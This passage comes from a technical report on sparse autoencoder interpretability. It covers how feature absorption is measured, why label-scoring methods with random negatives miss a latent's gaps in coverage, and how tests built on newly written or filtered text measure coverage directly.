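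The rule works because a latent for a single word adds very little. The "short" latent helps detect only the few tokens that are variants of "short", so it won't raise the score for S by 0.03. But the rule would misclassify a latent that had taken over a large block of S-words. Because that latent would raise the score by more than the threshold, the rule would count it as part of a split and would not count those words as missing from the general latent. The general latent would still fail to detect them, though a person reading its label would expect it to.

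### Counting absorption by ablation

Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" experiment into a procedure that can run on every letter in every SAE:

1. Use k-sparse probing to find the main latents for the letter, including any splits.
2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all of the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
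3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much the model's answer depends on every latent. They use integrated gradients here, an approximation that avoids a separate run for each latent.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. This gives the absorption rate.

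Chanin and colleagues chose the two cutoffs in step 4 by looking through cases by hand. The cosine cutoff is so loose that a random direction would pass it about one time in nine, so in an SAE with 16,384 latents, nearly 2,000 might pass by chance. This looseness does little harm because they use the cutoff only to screen out obviously irrelevant latents before the ablation, which takes more compute. The cutoff on the effect mainly determines which latents pass, and they say any value from 0.5 to 3.0 should give similar results.

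The absorption rate counts only the missed tokens that pass the test in step 4, so it can be lower than the share of the concept that a latent misses. Suppose the probe classifies 1,000 S-tokens correctly, the main latent does not activate on 150 of them, and 60 of those 150 pass the test (all invented figures). The absorption rate is 6%, but the latent misses 15% of these tokens, which puts its coverage at 85%. The other 90 missed tokens are also exceptions to the label. Several latents may carry the S direction there, or the SAE may have failed to represent the letter.

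Chanin and colleagues call their metric conservative because it undercounts absorption. It excludes tokens where two latents absorb the feature together, since neither would lead the other by enough. It also excludes tokens where the main latent still fires weakly, so it misses all partial absorption. They still found absorption in every SAE they tested. Rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs and varied widely between letters, with no obvious pattern across layers. They also trained SAEs, some with a TopK design, on early layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found absorption there too.

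The method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers (numbered from 0). Around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where it produces the answer. Changing a latent at the word's position in later layers therefore has little effect, whether or not absorption has occurred. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in those layers, but they can't confirm this with their metric.

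### Counting absorption by projection

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of eight evaluations that has become the standard way to compare SAEs. It replaces the ablation step with a measurement that works at any layer. Karvonen and colleagues also wanted to include partial and shared absorption, because in some SAEs most of the cases they inspected involved one or both, so the original metric would miss most of the absorption in those SAEs.

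Their metric measures how much each latent contributes along the probe direction. If latent $i$ fires with strength $a_i$, its decoder direction is $d_i$ and the probe direction is $p$ (both of length 1), its contribution is $a_i\,d_i \cdot p$. For each token that the probe classifies correctly, they compute three quantities:

- $T$, the amount of the probe direction in the model's original activation
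- $M$, the total contribution of the main latents
- $A$, the total contribution of the other latents that contribute a positive amount

If $M$ is less than $T$, the main latents don't account for all of the letter information, and the token gets an absorption score of

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

Otherwise the score is zero. An SAE's overall score is the average across all tokens the probe classifies correctly. The published charts show 1 minus this average, so a higher number there means less absorption.

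Some examples show how this differs from the ablation metric. The partial case uses the values from the toy experiment in which the parent's strength varied, and the last row is invented:

| Case | $T$ | $M$ | $A$ | Projection score | Ablation metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full absorption by one latent | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Counts, if the effect is large enough |
| Partial absorption | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.78 | Doesn't count |
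| Main latent fires normally, others overlap slightly | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.23 | Doesn't count |

The partial case is a clear improvement because a detector with a cutoff of 0.5 would miss that token. The last row is more worrying because the token gets a score of 0.23 even though the main latent works correctly. The remaining latents contribute 0.25 in one direction and 0.10 in the other. Karvonen and colleagues define settings that could prevent this, including a minimum share for the other latents and a minimum cosine similarity with the probe. However, the defaults of 0 for the share and −1 for the cosine similarity exclude nothing, and any number of latents may count. In an SAE with an L0 of 59, dozens of other latents fire on a typical token, and about half of them would have a slightly positive cosine similarity with any given direction by chance.

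I wouldn't read the default score as the share of a concept that a latent misses, but it should still be useful for comparing SAEs of similar L0, since they are all scored the same way. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that absorption got worse as SAEs got wider, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which also had the best absorption scores overall at the usual levels of sparsity. This agrees with the toy experiment on the same design. The results differed substantially in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, which they attribute to its weaker ability with concepts such as spelling.

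### Capitalisation, where the metrics disagree

Both metrics were developed on first letters. Dvořák (2026), in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, tried them on other properties that a program can check, mainly whether a token starts with a capital letter. His blog post has not been peer reviewed, but he has published his code and results.

He began by reproducing the first-letter result with 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12. The absorption rate rose from 1.0% at an L0 of 445 to 12.7% at an L0 of 22, the same trend that Chanin and colleagues found. The curve for last letters was similar, so absorption isn't limited to the start of a word.

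The metrics gave different results for capitalisation. The projection metric flagged 12% of 130 tokens. When Dvořák replaced the capitalisation direction with a random one as a control, the metric flagged 3%. The ablation metric flagged none of 727 candidate tokens in Gemma 2 2B and none of 273 in Gemma 2 9B.

He checked some simple explanations for the zeros. The 9B model could do the capitalisation task, with 91% accuracy. The ablation metric also worked at that layer, where it gave a rate of 4.5% for spelling. When he made the first-letter task harder, so that the model's accuracy fell to about 90%, the metric still gave absorption rates of roughly 2% to 3.5%. Weak performance on capitalisation therefore doesn't explain the zeros.

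Dvořák concludes that the projection metric overstates absorption for this property. He suggests that the SAE spreads capitalisation across several latents because it is common, and that one latent may stand out geometrically without the model using it as a substitute. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The 95% confidence intervals for 12% and 3% overlap slightly (7.7% to 19.1% and 1.4% to 8.1%), and capitalisation was the only property beyond spelling with enough tokens for a proper test. All the SAEs came from the same collection.

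He tested a version of the projection metric that flags a token only when a single other latent dominates, with a ratio of 3. The default score that Karvonen and colleagues describe allows any number of latents to contribute, without requiring one to dominate. His 12% is therefore not the default SAEBench score, which could well be higher because it also counts small overlaps.

The zeros may also result from how the ablation metric works, since it requires one latent to have a much larger effect than all the others. If several latents represent capitalisation together, the metric will return zero no matter how often the main latent fails to activate. If Dvořák chose his candidate tokens as Chanin and colleagues did, they were all tokens that the probe classified correctly and the main latents missed. All 727 tokens would then be exceptions to a label such as "capitalised words", and the zero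 would mean only that no single latent was responsible for any of them. The exceptions matter more than their cause to someone deciding whether to trust the label.

His spelling results suggest that the metrics differ even on the task they were designed for. When the model's accuracy on first letters rose from 53% to 97%, the absorption rate measured by ablation rose from 1.1% to 3.0%, while the rate measured by projection stayed at around 60%. The ablation rate should depend somewhat on accuracy, because an ablation can't do much damage to an answer the model already got wrong. The twentyfold gap at 97% accuracy is harder to interpret, since the two rates may not have the same set of tokens in the denominator. Still, the gap is a good reason to name the metric when quoting an absorption rate.

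### An audit that left absorption out

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked how reliable SAEBench's scores are. He repeated evaluations with different random seeds, tracked scores as SAEs trained, and tested some of the metrics on synthetic data with 16,384 known concepts. Two metrics did badly enough that he recommends against using them. One measures whether removing a few latents damages only the intended classifier, and its scores tended to fall as SAEs trained. The other measures how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier, and it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true concepts, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

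Chanin did not audit the absorption metric. He explains in a footnote that it is meant to diagnose a specific failure, not to measure general quality. That is a fair reason to leave it out of a study of general quality, but the audit therefore neither supports nor undermines the metric. He is also first author on the original absorption paper and helped implement the metric in SAEBench, so an audit by someone else would be useful.

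The audit tested k-sparse probing, which both absorption metrics use to pick the main latents. SAEBench's standard version, limited to one latent, gave an average accuracy of 0.722 on a Gemma Scope SAE, and two SAEs' scores would have to differ by at least 0.035 for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5 needed a difference of only 0.004, and Chanin found it the most reliable metric he tested. Those datasets cover topics such as professions and languages, so the exact figures don't carry over to first letters.

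In his synthetic data, one-latent probing scores for single concepts that the SAEs were wide enough to learn had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the SAEs' decoder directions matched the true concepts. Their correlation with whether the latents fired on the right inputs was only 0.31, and it was −0.22 when the probes used 16 latents. This is partly because the classifier can set its own threshold for each latent, so a latent can fire too often without lowering the score. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that a latent fires on the inputs its label describes. Checking that requires counting directly when the latent fires, as Chanin and colleagues did for first letters.

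### Concepts without an answer key

The main weakness of the first-letter test is that it covers so little of an SAE. With one latent per letter, it examines 26 of 16,384 latents, or about 0.16%, plus a few more for letters split across several latents. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for every SAEBench metric that needs known answers. Spelling may also be an unusual case. The parent concept, the first letter, always applies to its children, which are mostly single words, and representing the letter is useful to the model only on tasks that call for it. A concept such as "deceptive behaviour" has no word list to check against, and people would disagree about many cases.

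The post *looking for feature absorption automatically* proposes a way to look for absorption without knowing the answers or naming the concept in advance. It uses a second SAE, trained on the same layer or a nearby one, that doesn't share the first SAE's absorption. Zeroing the "short" latent in the first SAE should then affect two latents in the second, for "short" and "starts with S", because the absorbing latent was supplying both directions. Zeroing the general S latent should affect only "starts with S". Absorption could therefore be detected by finding two latents in the first SAE that affect the same latent in the second. The argument is heuristic, though, and two SAEs trained on similar data might well absorb some of the same words.

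The test also measures latents against labels that the researchers chose, not labels from an explainer. Latent 6510's automatic label on Neuronpedia doesn't mention S, so the latent's failure to fire on "short" is an exception to the researchers' label but not to the automatic one.

The studies described here show that a carefully chosen label can fit almost everything a latent fires on and still be wrong about a word as common as "short". None of them measured how often an automatic explainer makes the same mistake. That would require taking latents known to miss certain tokens, having an explainer label them in the usual way, and counting how many of the missed tokens fit the explainer's labels.

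## Why a label with exceptions can still score well

Researchers usually check an explainer's label by giving it to a second language model, the scorer, which has to predict from the label alone where the latent fires. The label's score measures how accurate those predictions are. A label that is too broad leads the scorer to predict firings on text that fits the label but doesn't activate the latent. Such a label often still scores well, because the common methods pick the non-firing test examples at random, and random text rarely contains one of these exceptions.

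### How the scoring methods work

The oldest method, simulation, dates from OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2's neurons. The scorer reads the label and a snippet, and predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted strengths $c_i$ and the real strengths $a_i$ over all $n$ tokens:

$$r = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(c_i - \bar{c})}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

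Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{c}$ are the averages, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard deviations. Half of the snippets are top-activating examples and half are random text. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) calls this top-and-random sampling.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so EleutherAI tried two simpler tests in 2024. In detection, the scorer reads five snippets at a time and has to pick the ones in which the latent fires. The test for each latent uses 50 snippets in which it fires, five from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 20 random snippets in which it doesn't. In fuzzing, the latent fires in every snippet, and the scorer has to decide whether the marked tokens are the ones it fires on. The marks are correct in 50 snippets, and in the other 20 they are on randomly chosen tokens where the latent doesn't fire.

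For both tests, EleutherAI reports balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on the 50 positive cases and its accuracy on the 20 negative ones. Scoring five snippets takes about 780 prompt tokens with either test and about 24,000 with simulation. At 2024 prices for GPT-4o mini, doing this for each of a million latents cost $125 with either test and $4,700 with simulation.

SAEBench, the benchmark suite described in the previous section, uses a version of detection. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write out the procedure:

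1. Collect 21-token windows of text. Some are around the latent's strongest firings, some are around weaker firings (with stronger ones more likely to be chosen), and some are random.
2. Give the explainer 10 of the strongest and 5 of the weaker windows, with the firing tokens marked, and ask for a short label.
3. Give the scorer the label and 14 new windows in random order with nothing marked. Two are from the strongest group, two from the weaker group and ten are random.
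4. Count the latent as active in a window if its strength on any token exceeds 1% of the highest strength in the strongest group.

The score is the share of the 14 windows that the scorer gets right:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m], \qquad M = 14$$

where $y_m$ is 1 if the latent is active in window $m$ and 0 if not, $\hat{y}_m$ is the scorer's prediction, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when they match. Wang and colleagues call this "average precision" in their main text, but the formula is plain accuracy.

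If the latent does not fire in any of the ten random windows, a scorer that always answers "none" gets 10 of the 14 right, so the baseline score is already 0.71. The threshold in step 4 also hides partial absorption. SAEBench would count the weak firings from the toy experiment, at 0.12 or 0.22 instead of 1.00, as ordinary firings, so a label that covers them would lose no points.

| Method | Where the latent fires | Where the latent is silent |
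|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Top-activating snippets | Most random snippets, and the silent tokens in top-activating ones |
| Detection | 50 snippets from the whole range of strengths | 20 random silent snippets |
| Fuzzing | 50 correctly marked snippets | Random silent tokens in 20 activating snippets |
| SAEBench | 4 windows | 10 random windows, nearly all silent for a rare latent |

### The odds of meeting an exception

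Suppose that a concept occurs in 1 of every 1,000 snippets, and that a latent fires on 80% of the snippets with the concept and on nothing else. Its precision is 100% and its coverage is 80%. In a million snippets, 1,000 fit the label, the latent fires on 800 of them, and the other 200 are the hole. The latent is silent on 999,200 snippets in total, so the chance that a random silent snippet falls in the hole is

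$$\frac{200}{999{,}200} \approx \frac{1}{5{,}000}$$

With ten random negatives, the chance of including at least one such case is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{5{,}000}\right)^{10} \approx 0.2\%$$

In the other 99.8% of tests, a perfect scorer with this label gets a perfect score. Even if coverage were only 10%, it would still get a perfect score about 99% of the time. A perfect score is therefore almost no evidence that coverage is high.

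Averaging over many latents doesn't help either. If 1,000 latents all had the 20% hole, about two would have an exception among their ten negative test examples. Each exception would lower that latent's score by 1/14 of a point, so the average score would fall by about 0.00014.

More negatives help only in proportion, but the frequency of the concept makes a big difference. The table shows the chance that a test includes at least one exception when the latent misses 20% of the snippets that fit:

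| Share of snippets with the concept | 10 random negatives | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 1 in 5 | 39% | 62% | 91% |

Random negatives are a reasonable test for a concept as common as the one in the last row, but most SAE latents are rare. EleutherAI pointed out in 2024 that random negatives are a weak test of what it calls precision (coverage in this report), and that the problem gets worse as latents become sparser and more specific.

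### Whole snippets and single tokens

Detection should reveal a label's exceptions when the concept is common, as first letters are. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of tokens start with S and that they are spread evenly through the text. About 81% of 32-token snippets then contain at least one S-token. If an S latent misses a random fifth of S-tokens, about 28% of the snippets on which it is silent contain a missed S-token. Ten negatives drawn at random from these silent snippets would include at least one with a missed S-token 96% of the time, so the label "starts with S" would lose points.

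Detection scoring still understates how often the latent misses S-words, because a snippet counts as active if the latent fires anywhere in it. A missed word doesn't change how the snippet is counted if the latent fires on another word there. The latent fires on only 80% of S-tokens, but it fires in 90% of the snippets that contain an S-word, which is 73% of all snippets.

An exception for a single word is harder to find. If the latent misses only "short", and "short" makes up 1% of S-words, about 79% of the snippets with "short" also contain another S-word on which the latent fires. Detection counts these snippets as successes for the label. Ten random negatives would include one with "short" only about 15% of the time.

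Simulation compares predictions token by token, so another S-word can't hide the miss. A test with 50 snippets of this length has 1,600 tokens and would include "short" a little more than half the time. But it would also include about 80 S-words, and one wrong prediction among them would lower a perfect correlation by less than 0.01, which is too little to notice.

Fuzzing also works with tokens, but it uses no snippets in which the latent never activates. An exception can count against the label only if it appears in an activating snippet and happens to be wrongly marked. With one mark per snippet, the chance that any of the 20 wrong marks falls on "short" is about 1%. EleutherAI inspected its results by hand and found that the scorer mostly failed to recognise the wrongly marked snippets. It suspected that the task was too hard, which it found worrying because the wrong marks were random.

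### Broad labels lose less than narrow ones

Missing an exception would matter less if scores treated all mistakes alike. They don't, as EleutherAI's example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" shows. Suppose that "stop" occurs in 1 of every 1,000 snippets, that a quarter of these have one of the two words before it, and that "don't" accounts for 60% of that quarter (all invented). With a perfect scorer, the three obvious labels get these detection scores on average:

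| Label | Coverage | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 25% | 100% | 0.9996 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 100% | 60% | 0.80 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The first label is wrong about three quarters of the cases it describes, but its score is almost the same as the correct label's. The second label predicts only firings that happen, but it loses a fifth of a point because many test snippets contain "won't".

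When it is unclear whether the broad label or a narrow one is right, the broad one is therefore the better choice if only the score matters. EleutherAI suggested showing explainers their scores so that they could improve their labels step by step. With random negatives, this feedback would tend to broaden labels whenever a narrow one missed some firings, and would do very little to make them narrower again.

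### Which metrics respond to a label that is too broad

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics for this problem, using units from vision and language models. For each unit, they started with the correct concept and a list of the inputs that contain it. In their Extra Labels Test, they doubled the list by adding random inputs, which makes the label too broad. In their Missing Labels Test, they removed a random half of the list, which makes the label too narrow. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases.

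Like EleutherAI, they use "Recall" for what this report calls precision, and "Precision" for coverage. If the original label was perfect, doubling the list leaves precision at 100% and lowers coverage to 50%.

They measured the share of units for which the score dropped by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passed if this share was above 90% in every test. These are some of the results on real units:

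| Metric | Drops when the label is too broad | Drops when the label is too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (their "Recall") | 0% | 98.7% |
| Coverage (their "Precision") | 99.8% | 45.7% |
| Accuracy | 70.4% | 23.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 53.7% | 98.7% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 60.3% | 87.8% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| F1 | 99.8% | 93.7% |

The 0% for precision is unavoidable, since the extra inputs don't change it. Many studies measure only precision, by showing people the strongest examples and asking whether the label fits them. Coverage alone is no better, because labels that are too narrow score well on it.

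Accuracy, which SAEBench uses, and balanced accuracy, which EleutherAI uses for detection and fuzzing, both fail the Extra Labels Test. The percentages don't carry over directly to detection and SAEBench, which use small samples with extra activating text, but the cause is the same. If a unit fires on 1 input in 1,000, doubling the number of inputs its label covers adds mistakes on about 1 in 1,000 of the inputs where the unit doesn't fire, so balanced accuracy falls by only about 0.0005. Oikarinen and colleagues found that when the concept occurs in more than 10% of inputs, every metric except precision passes the test in their simulations.

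The two rows for correlation use the same formula on different samples. Correlation passes when the inputs are a uniform sample and fails when half of them come from the 0.2% with the strongest activations. A separate test measured how well each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones for units with known functions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0. Uniform correlation scored 0.88, the best result, and the top-and-random version scored 0.66.

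The test made labels too broad by adding random pictures, but in practice an overly broad label for a latent that fires on dogs would be "animals". Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results.

Their advice to use a metric that passes both tests is sound, but a better formula can't make up for exceptions that are missing from the sample. In the example with a concept in 1 of 1,000 snippets, a uniform sample would need about 50,000 snippets to include ten exceptions. At EleutherAI's 2024 prices, running detection on that many would cost about $1.25 per latent, or $20,000 for an SAE with 16,384 latents. The scorer would also have to be extremely accurate, because if it wrongly accepted just 1% of unrelated snippets, the ten real exceptions would be mixed in with about 500 false ones. This is why later researchers look for text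 that resembles the activating text but doesn't activate the latent, instead of adding more random text.

### SAEs with more holes get better scores

If label scores mostly reward precision, then SAEs whose latents have high precision and low coverage should score well. Results from Karvonen and colleagues fit this prediction. Label scores generally rose for every design as the SAEs widened from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and often rose as they got sparser. Both changes also make absorption worse.

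The scores are partly right, because a wider SAE probably does have more specific latents, and a short label can more accurately describe what such a latent fires on. But someone choosing an SAE by its label score alone would tend to pick one with more absorption.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise a broader doubt about whether high scores show that an SAE has learned anything meaningful. They trained SAEs in which some parts were kept random or nearly random, and labelled 200 latents from each. They tested the labels with a larger version of detection, using 50 activating snippets and 50 random non-activating ones per latent. The score is accuracy, so guessing gets 0.5. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal ones.

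That headline comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because the SAEs it uses could still learn real concepts. Their decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, but the encoder could train freely. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to the starting direction. Latent 1085, the absorbing latent for "short", had a similarity of only 0.12 with the S direction, and that was enough to affect the model's spelling.

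A stricter baseline fixes the encoder weights at random values and trains only the decoder and the firing thresholds. This baseline is more relevant to labels because the encoder determines when a latent fires. Only about 30% of these latents scored above 0.7, so the scores separate them from normal latents, but 30% is still a little surprising. To score well, a label only has to name something common to the snippets where a latent fires but missing from random text, and this is apparently possible even for a partly random latent.

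With 50 random negatives, this test would include an exception from the earlier hypothetical hole only about 1% of the time, so the scores are a poor measure of coverage for either kind of SAE. Korznikov and colleagues also report that most SAE designs recover only 7% to 9% of the true concepts in one set of artificial data. They measure recovery by the cosine similarity between a true direction and the nearest decoder direction, which doesn't measure coverage either.

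Label scores also poorly predict how well latents work for steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations to change its output. Across 90 SAEs, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.30 between label scores and steering performance, and about zero once they had selected the latents that steered best. This is a reason not to use label scores as a general measure of quality. It isn't evidence about holes, because steering depends on the decoder direction and not on when the latent fires, so a latent with a large hole could still steer well.

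### Scoring latents without a label

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, assess latents without using labels. They consider a latent interpretable if a person who has seen some examples can tell text that activates it from text that doesn't, even if no one can describe the difference in a sentence. This keeps a bad or lucky label from affecting how interpretable the latent is judged to be.

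Their main test is intruder detection. A person or a language model sees five 32-token snippets, four that activate the latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick the one that doesn't. The four activating snippets come from the same tenth of the latent's range of activation strengths, and the tokens that activate it are marked. The intruder has random tokens marked, so the marks alone don't identify it. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. People were right 64% of the time on average across 105 latents, and 78% when the activating snippets came from the strongest tenth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores.

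An intruder from a latent's hole would be very hard to spot because it would look like the other four snippets, so it should lower the latent's score if it ever appeared. But Paulo and Belrose draw intruders from text that activates other latents and not the one they are testing. In their main SAEs, 32 latents fire on every token, so nearly any snippet qualifies and the pool is close to random text. For the rare concept in the earlier example, a set of 100 prompts would have only about a 2% chance of including an intruder from the hole, and usually only one prompt would contain one.

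Their second test, example embedding, has the same weakness because it also compares activating snippets with random silent ones. A small model turns each snippet into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the latent scores well if the embeddings of its activating snippets are closer to each other than to those of the silent snippets. The scores correlate at 0.87 with fuzzing scores and 0.78 with human intruder scores, so the test may be a good substitute for either that takes less compute, but it can't find exceptions that they would miss.

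A variation on the intruder test is more promising for detecting partial absorption. All five snippets activate the same latent, but one comes from a different part of the range of strengths. When four came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time, so weak firings often look different from strong ones even without a label. The test might therefore reveal a general latent that fires weakly on one word and strongly on the rest. However, weak firings can also look different because the text is less related to the concept, and the test can't distinguish the two causes. It also can't detect full absorption, because the latent doesn't fire on the absorbed word and there is nothing to compare.

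### Training on labels that fit the firings

Scores also affect which labels people keep and use as training data. Meng and colleagues trained SAEVerbalizer on Neuronpedia labels, which vary a lot in quality, so they first had a language model rate each label. The model rated how coherent the pattern in the top-activating examples was, how specific the label was, and how consistently the examples supported it.

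None of these ratings rewards coverage. The first and third depend entirely on text where the latent fires, so they are close to a precision test. The specificity rating could help by removing vague labels, but without text where the latent doesn't fire, it can't measure whether the latent fires throughout the category the label names. The label "words starting with S" is coherent, specific and well supported by the examples, and would probably pass even if the latent missed hundreds of S-words.

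The final evaluation doesn't measure coverage either. A language model compares each new label with the Neuronpedia label for the same latent and decides whether they agree. The best version of the system produced labels that agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3% of latents in a general test set and 80.5% of 200 latents chosen by stricter standards from the start of the SAE's numbering. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't show that a label is correct.

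When a new label disagrees with the Neuronpedia label, the new one may sometimes be better. One latent consistently fires most strongly on the word "forever". Its Neuronpedia label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the new system's label is just "forever". Another latent fires most strongly on "lively", but its Neuronpedia label is "energetic social activities and atmospheres". If these latents don't fire on words such as "eternal" and "energetic", the Neuronpedia labels have low coverage, and the narrower label for the first latent is an improvement, though an evaluation based on agreement might count it as a mistake. Running the latents on a few sentences with those other words would show whether they fire on them, but the published examples only include text where the latents fire.

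### What the scores can do

Despite these problems, the scores are useful for their original purpose, checking whether a label fits the text that activates a latent. For example, latent 6510 has the automatic label "references to specific theories or methods in a scientific context", but it fires mostly on S-words in all kinds of text. A scorer using this label would probably reject many of the activating snippets, and the low score would be a fair warning. Errors like this are probably common enough to justify testing every latent, since the test takes little compute.

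Researchers can also use the scores to compare explainers. In EleutherAI's tests, stronger models wrote labels with higher scores, and labels based on the whole range of activation strengths scored better than labels based only on the top examples. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, which takes much more compute. If two explainers are equally prone to writing broad labels, random negatives will miss the exceptions for both, and the ranking will still reflect how well their labels fit the firings. But the comparison is misleading when one explainer writes broader labels, because those labels gain points for including more firings and lose almost none for including text where the latent doesn't fire.

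EleutherAI envisioned using scores that take little compute to map a whole SAE, then using more compute-intensive methods to study the latents that matter. That seems sensible, as long as nobody skips the second step because of a high score. A latent intended as a detector should get a separate coverage test even if its label scored 1.00.

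## Testing a latent on newly written text that fits its label

Researchers can avoid the weakness of random test text by starting with text that fits the label and measuring the share on which the latent fires. This share is the latent's coverage, at least for the kind of text they used. The rare latent in the previous section misses 20% of the text that contains its concept. Ten random snippets on which it was silent had only a 0.2% chance of including one of these misses, while ten random snippets that all contain the concept have an 89% chance.

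Suitable text is hard to get. A person or a language model has to write or find it, and the test's result depends on which cases they come up with.

### Sentences written from neuron labels

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons on newly written text. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the collection. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit and wrote a sentence around each one. They also measured precision by searching a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and having GPT-3.5 judge whether the words it fired on fit the label.

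On average, coverage was 64% and precision was 50% (the paper's terms are precision and recall, respectively). The mean F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons. So even the neurons with the best-scoring labels did not activate on more than a third of the text those labels describe. Within this group, higher simulation scores did not go with higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), though the simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range can hide a correlation.

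Huang and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each neuron's activation, which raised the F1 to 0.60. A probe on the 16 neurons with the most similar labels reached 0.73, only slightly better than the 0.69 from a probe on 16 random neurons.

They give the example of a neuron labeled "the years 2000 and 2001" that fires only on "2000". A simulation test would almost never include 2001, but about half of the sentences written from the label would, so coverage would be about 50%.

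The failures can also suggest a better label. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on days only when they followed the word "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". The explainer had apparently left out a condition about the preceding word, which made the label both too broad and too narrow.

Sentences written to test a label are useful only if they fit it. Huang and colleagues checked theirs by hand, found that over 95% were valid, and removed the rest. Most of the mistakes involved spelling and other properties of a word's form, because GPT-3.5 doesn't see individual letters, so they checked those cases with a program instead. Such a check matters for first letters, where absorption is best documented. If a language model writes a list of S-words, one line of code can remove any that don't start with S, so that they aren't counted as misses by the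 latent. Labels about form had higher coverage than the others, at 78% compared with 62%.

These results are for neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, so the figures don't apply to SAE latents. Those mixed responses probably explain the low precision more than they explain the other results.

### Searching existing text instead

A language model asked for examples of a concept tends to write typical ones. If the examples a latent misses are unusual, the model may never write them. *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering* (Turner, Jermyn and Batson, Anthropic, July 2024) avoids this problem by having a model search existing text for the concept. The model then only has to recognise the concept, and unusual examples appear about as often as they do in real writing.

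Turner and colleagues tested latents that Anthropic had showcased in an earlier study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated each one's relevance to a given concept from 0 to 10. The researchers then checked whether the concept's latent fired anywhere in the most relevant snippets. They had planned to test four concepts but dropped the Golden Gate Bridge because it was too rare in the snippets. The remaining three were brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions.

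All three showcased latents failed to fire on most of the relevant snippets, even though firing on any one of a snippet's 128 tokens counted as a success. The brain sciences latent didn't fire on a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue, which Claude had rated 10. The tourist attractions latent didn't fire on a description of Angkor Wat, rated 9.

"Brain sciences" may be a loose name for a latent that detects something narrower. Turner and colleagues found some support for this. A second latent tended to fire very close to the word "brain", often where the showcased one did not fire, so the concept seems to be divided among several latents. But they couldn't find a set of interpretable latents that accounted for every clear case.

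For each concept, another latent fired on more of the relevant snippets than the showcased latent did. A latent for the history of tourist attractions fired on every snippet rated 9 or higher. For brain sciences, the latent with the highest coverage responded to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, which aren't always about the brain. Picking the latent with the highest coverage can therefore lower precision.

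Filtering takes too many model calls to use on a whole SAE. At 160,000 ratings per concept, an SAE with 16,384 latents would need about 2.6 billion ratings. Filtering makes more sense for a few latents that someone intends to rely on.

### New text without a label

The tests so far all begin with a name for what the latent detects. When the latent is silent, the name may be wrong or the latent may be unreliable, a problem taken up in a later section. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, leave the name out. Their method works as follows:

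1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model and the SAE, and collect 15 snippets in which the latent fires. Ten are the strongest firings and five come from the rest, with stronger firings more likely to be chosen. Each snippet has the firing token and ten tokens on either side.
2. Give GPT-4.1 mini the 15 snippets, with the firing tokens marked, and ask for new text that would also make the latent fire. The prompt asks it to keep whatever the examples share and to vary only what they vary.
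3. Run ten of the new texts through the model and record the share on which the latent fires. This share is the latent's sensitivity.

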